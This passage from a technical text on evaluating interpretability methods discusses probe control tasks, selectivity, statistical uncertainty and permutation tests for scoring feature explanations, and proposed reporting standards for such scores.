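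A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A more flexible probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. Accuracy on the real task alone would not show this difference.

Subtracting control accuracy can also change which layer of a network looks best. Hewitt and Liang compared two layers of ELMo, an older language model. The first layer had slightly higher accuracy (97.2% to 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity, which is accuracy minus control accuracy (31.4 points to 26.0). The layers tie when selectivity is divided by the largest gain possible over the control. The control accuracies must be 71.2% for the first layer and 65.2% for the second, so the rescaled scores are 26.0/28.8 = 0.90 and 31.4/34.8 = 0.90. A difference and a rescaled excess can therefore support different conclusions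 from the same four numbers, which is a good reason to publish all four.

A control task can fail outright if the network already represents what the control is supposed to exclude. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that identifies parts of speech by prompting the language model. The method scored 74.5% on random word labels, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real labels, which made it look like the least selective method tested. The paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. Control tasks assume that the network's representations contain nothing useful for learning the random labels, but those labels depend only on which word is present, and a language model certainly represents that. The "Chris" case is similar because the baseline scores well by using the same information that makes the explanation correct.

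Another approach is to penalise each method for the information it uses. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes this for probes, measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded using the representations. Memorising thousands of arbitrary labels takes many bits, so a probe that does this scores worse. The same approach would penalise an explanation consisting of a table with a number for each of 50,000 tokens much more than a single word such as "Chris".

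### How much of the gap could be chance?

A score also has to exceed its baseline by more than the luck of which items are in the test. Suppose a scorer is right on a share p₊ of n₊ activating items and a share p₋ of n₋ non-activating ones. If the items are independent, the standard error of its balanced accuracy is

SE = ½ × √[ p₊(1 − p₊)/n₊ + p₋(1 − p₋)/n₋ ]

For a scorer that guesses at random, both shares are 0.5. With 50 items in each class, the standard error is 0.05. With 20 activating and 5 non-activating items, as in Neuronpedia's stored runs, it is 0.125. Most of this error comes from the five non-activating items, so even unlimited activating items would only reduce it to 0.11.

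For a single feature, a score of 0.70 is four standard errors above chance on the larger test but only 1.6 on the smaller one. Averaging over 500 features reduces a standard error of 0.125 to 0.006, so small tests can support claims about a whole SAE that they can't support about any one explanation.

Small tests also make it easy to find a baseline that looks impressive by trying many rules. If a researcher tries 20 independent rules that all guess at random, the best score will average about 0.59 on the larger test and about 0.73 on the smaller one. Choosing the rule on one set of features and scoring it on another removes this advantage.

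When a scorer and a baseline answer the same items, only the items that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. Suppose the scorer gets 74 of 100 items right and the baseline gets 62, with 22 items that only the scorer gets right and 10 that only the baseline gets right. Under a sign test, the probability that 32 fair coin flips would split at least this unevenly is about 5%. For a single feature, this accuracy gap of 0.12 is therefore only borderline evidence that the scorer beats the baseline.

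The tokens in a simulation test are not independent, because tokens from the same passage share a topic and often a burst of activity. Treating 640 tokens from ten passages as 640 separate observations would make the score look far too certain. Resampling whole passages is safer, although ten passages give only a rough estimate of the uncertainty.

### A test with shuffled explanations

A permutation test avoids most of these assumptions. The researcher scores the real explanation, then scores K explanations from other features with the same scorer and items. The p-value is

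p = (1 + number of shuffled explanations that score at least as high) / (K + 1)

If the real explanation had no special connection to the feature, its score would be equally likely to hold any rank among the K + 1 scores, where K is the number of shuffled explanations. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/(K + 1). Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 shuffled explanations, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99. If one of 19 shuffled explanations matches or beats the real one, p is 2/20 = 0.10.

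*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses ten permutations for its control probes. That is plenty for estimating the baseline, and on one task the control averages all lay between 0.498 and 0.502, while the real probes scored nearly 1. But a permutation test with only ten permutations could not give a p-value below 0.09.

Testing many features one at a time takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 features, about 50 useless explanations would pass at the 0.05 level by chance. A strict correction would require a p-value of 0.00005 for each feature, which takes 19,999 shuffled explanations per feature. Testing whether a whole set of explanations carries information takes only 19 reshufflings of the entire set, because the test compares averages.

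Passing this test shows that an explanation fits its feature better than a random one does, which is a weak claim. Many of the explanations that Huang's team found wrong about a third of the time would pass. As with any shuffled control, the random explanations may also push scores below what a scorer could get by guessing.

Shuffling within groups makes the test harder to pass by a known shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an intervention with a given hidden state will succeed. States early in the chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the success labels only among states at the same position. The real probes still scored higher in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other. A researcher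 could likewise shuffle explanations only among features that fire on similar tokens, so that naming the right topic would no longer be enough.

### What to report with a score

Chen proposes reporting each score next to the score of the best rule that doesn't use the explanation, tested on the same items and chosen from a list fixed in advance. The explanation's score counts as evidence about the explanation only if it beats the rule's score and if shuffling the explanation lowers it to the rule's level or below. Van der Ben and colleagues propose a reporting checklist along with their stability check.

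| | Chen | van der Ben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Best explanation-free rule from a fixed list | None |
| Shuffled explanations | Score must fall to the rule's level or below | None |
| Repeated draws | Not required | Report how many, and note a single draw as a limitation |
| Stability | Not required | Report the ICC, the top-k overlap, or both |
| Test data | Remove position and mark cues, and report the within-sequence part of simulation scores | Report the corpus and how activating examples were chosen |
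| Explainer | Not required | Report its name and version |

The proposals differ because they address different failures. Van der Ben and colleagues study reliability, or whether a score stays the same when arbitrary choices change, and they call stability a minimum condition for comparing scores. A scorer that relied on a position cue could easily pass their check, because the cue would be present in every draw. Conversely, a score could exceed that of Chen's rules on one draw and fall below it on the next.

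Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs clearly fail Chen's standard, because 0.838 is below 0.979. On natural windows, Jev passes with a score of 0.331, against 0.015 for the best position rule and 0.013 with shuffled explanations. The open Llama model scores 0.194, well above the rule, but it fails the shuffling condition because its shuffled score of 0.019 is 0.004 higher than the rule's. That difference is almost certainly noise, since even on 400 neurons Jev's shuffled average had a standard error of 0.004. The shuffling condition therefore needs a margin for sampling error, which Chen doesn't specify.

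Chen's rules don't use the text of the passages, so they can't show how well a scorer would do by guessing from that text without an explanation. The checklist from van der Ben and colleagues omits the scorer, which they kept fixed in their experiments, and the number of non-activating items. Without that number, readers can't calculate the plain accuracy of a constant answer.

Combining the proposals would be practical on a sample of features. Scoring five draws, each with the real explanations and 19 reshuffled sets, takes 100 runs. For 200 randomly chosen features, that requires about as much compute as scoring 20,000 features once, which is fewer than the 24,576 in a single GPT-2 small SAE. The explanation-free rules add almost no compute because they don't need a language model.
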